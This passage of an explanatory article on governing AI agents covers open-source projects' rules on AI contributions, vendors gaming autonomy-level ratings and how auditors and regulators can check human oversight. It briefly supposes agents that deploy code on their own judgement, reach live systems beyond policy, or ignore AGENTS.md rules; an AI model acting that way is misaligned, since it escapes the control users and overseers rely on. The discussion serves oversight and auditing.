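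An empty entry means the researchers found no public information, so a company may have done tests it didn't publish. They gave companies four weeks to correct the entries, but only four of the 30 sent substantive comments. Some products have probably improved since the end of 2025.

### What open-source projects allow

Open-source maintainers already enforce rules on AI because they have to review contributions from strangers. One contributor to Node.js, a widely used system for running JavaScript, submitted a 19,000-line change generated with Claude Code. More than 80 developers then signed a petition to ban AI-assisted contributions to the project.

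*To Ban or not to Ban?* analyses the rules of 67 projects and communities. Fourteen (20.9%) mainly prohibit AI contributions, 40 (59.7%) allow them under AI-specific conditions, and 13 (19.4%) apply the same quality standards to all work. The researchers looked for projects with AI rules, so these figures don't show how common each approach is across open source.

The bans often concern copyright. QEMU, which makes software for running virtual machines, declines any contribution it believes contains AI-generated code because the legal status of such code is unsettled, a problem that better tests or closer supervision would not solve. llama.cpp, a project for running models, lets contributors use AI only as an assistant and requires them to disclose it. The data-transfer tool curl holds contributors responsible for licensing and quality whether or not they used AI.

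Some projects write rules for the agents. The AGENTS.md file of JabRef, a reference manager, tells agents never to commit generated code without human review, write entire pull requests, or automate their submission. These rules can stop unwanted work before it reaches a maintainer, but only if the contributor's tool reads the file and the model follows it. The contributor can also delete these rules from their own copy.

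Limits on submitting code are harder to avoid. Jaeger, a monitoring tool, restricts how many pull requests a new contributor can have open at once. Kornia, a computer-vision library, requires test logs with functional changes, and the drawing tool tldraw automatically closes pull requests from outsiders. Maintainers can apply these rules without knowing which surface or model produced the code, but the rules also burden people who wrote everything by hand, and contributors can fake the test logs they paste.

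A few projects went further. The Zig programming language project moved from GitHub to another host, Codeberg, where it expected fewer violations of its AI ban because GitHub promoted AI features heavily. The curl project stopped paying rewards for security reports because the money had encouraged people to report invented flaws.

### Gaming the levels, and rules that go out of date

A vendor could meet the definition of an autonomy level without giving the user much control. For example, an agent could ask permission to reformat a file but deploy on its own judgement, and its user would still count as an approver. The vendor could also choose whichever scale gives the most reassuring rating. *Leveling Up Autonomy in Agentic AI* (Reavis, 2026) proposes six levels and places an agent that needs approval for every action at Level 1. The same agent could be at level 4 on the Feng scale if it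 does all the planning, and it would fit A3 under ExxonMobil's scheme.

Reavis, who heads the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, leaves open how an auditor would verify a claimed autonomy level and whether one agent should have several. An auditor could partly verify a level by checking the agent's permissions as well as its behaviour. Reavis argues that a policy confining an agent to development systems is meaningless if the agent can technically reach the live ones. An auditor can check whether the repair agent has credentials for the live shop without having to predict what the model will do. The auditor would also need to test the least restrictive mode a user can select.

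Some cases still depend on judgement. A certificate might require approval for "consequential" actions, and Feng and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may have trouble recognising them. A list of named actions, such as deploying code or issuing refunds, would be easier to audit but would omit any action its writers forgot.

A different weakness of interface rules is that the best design can change within a year. A regulator in 2025 could reasonably have required coding agents to ask before every command. Anthropic's 2026 study then found that an automated check blocked far more dangerous commands than people did. If the rule had also prevented the automated check from replacing those prompts, most users would have kept the weaker safeguard.

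Regulators can reduce this problem by specifying what a control must achieve. A requirement that users can stop an agent promptly, without leaving a payment half-finished, would apply to a button, a spoken command or an API request. Article 14 of the EU Act takes this approach to human oversight. *Separating Capability from Permission* likewise bases its levels on observable behaviour and decision-making authority, so they don't depend on a particular model or design.

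The drawback of broad requirements is that they are harder to check. An inspector can see whether a stop button exists, but has to run the agent to find out whether the button works during a payment. Feng and colleagues, in the interface study, want governments to prepare AI safety institutes and independent evaluators to do that testing.
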